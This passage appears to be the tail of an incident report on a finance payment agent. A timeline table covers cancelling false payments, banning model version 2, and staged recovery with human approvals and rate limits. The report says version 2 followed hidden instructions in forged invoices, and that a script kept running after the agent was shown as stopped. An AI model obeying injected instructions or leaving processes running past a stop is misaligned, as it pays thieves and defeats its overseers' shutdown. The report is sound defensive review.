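| 11.00 | Reeve | He cancels three false payments and releases 18 genuine ones, worth £27,000 | Account numbers from last week's backup |
| 2.00 p.m. | Shah | The bank returns £1,500; the thief has withdrawn the other £1,500 | The bank statement |
| 4.00 | Brandt: **prohibition** | She bans version 2 of the model, which follows hidden instructions | Each manager replies by the next evening |
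| 5.30 | Moss, in person, with Shah's agreement | He reconnects a rebuilt machine with new keys and no shell, and starts version 1 in reading mode | Version 1 lists none of the forged invoices for payment |
| 4 March, 8.00 a.m. | Shah | She lets the agent queue 30 payments an hour, with a clerk's approval for each | The clerk found no errors in 300 listed payments |
| Noon | Shah | She raises the limit to 120 an hour and ends the approvals | No wrong payments that morning |
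| 5 March, 8.00 a.m. | Shah | She raises the limit to 240 an hour, after warning the bank about larger batches | No wrong payments overnight |
| 6 March, 3.20 p.m. | Reeve | The agent finishes the backlog, which had reached about 3,760 invoices | Nothing is waiting |

The thief got £1,500. Pickering took two minutes to decide and two more to freeze the queue, but confirming the stop took almost an hour. Her dashboard showed the agent as stopped from 2.10, but the script kept running for another half-hour. None of the company's drills had included a program that keeps running after the agent stops, so Reeve adds a harmless one to the next drill.
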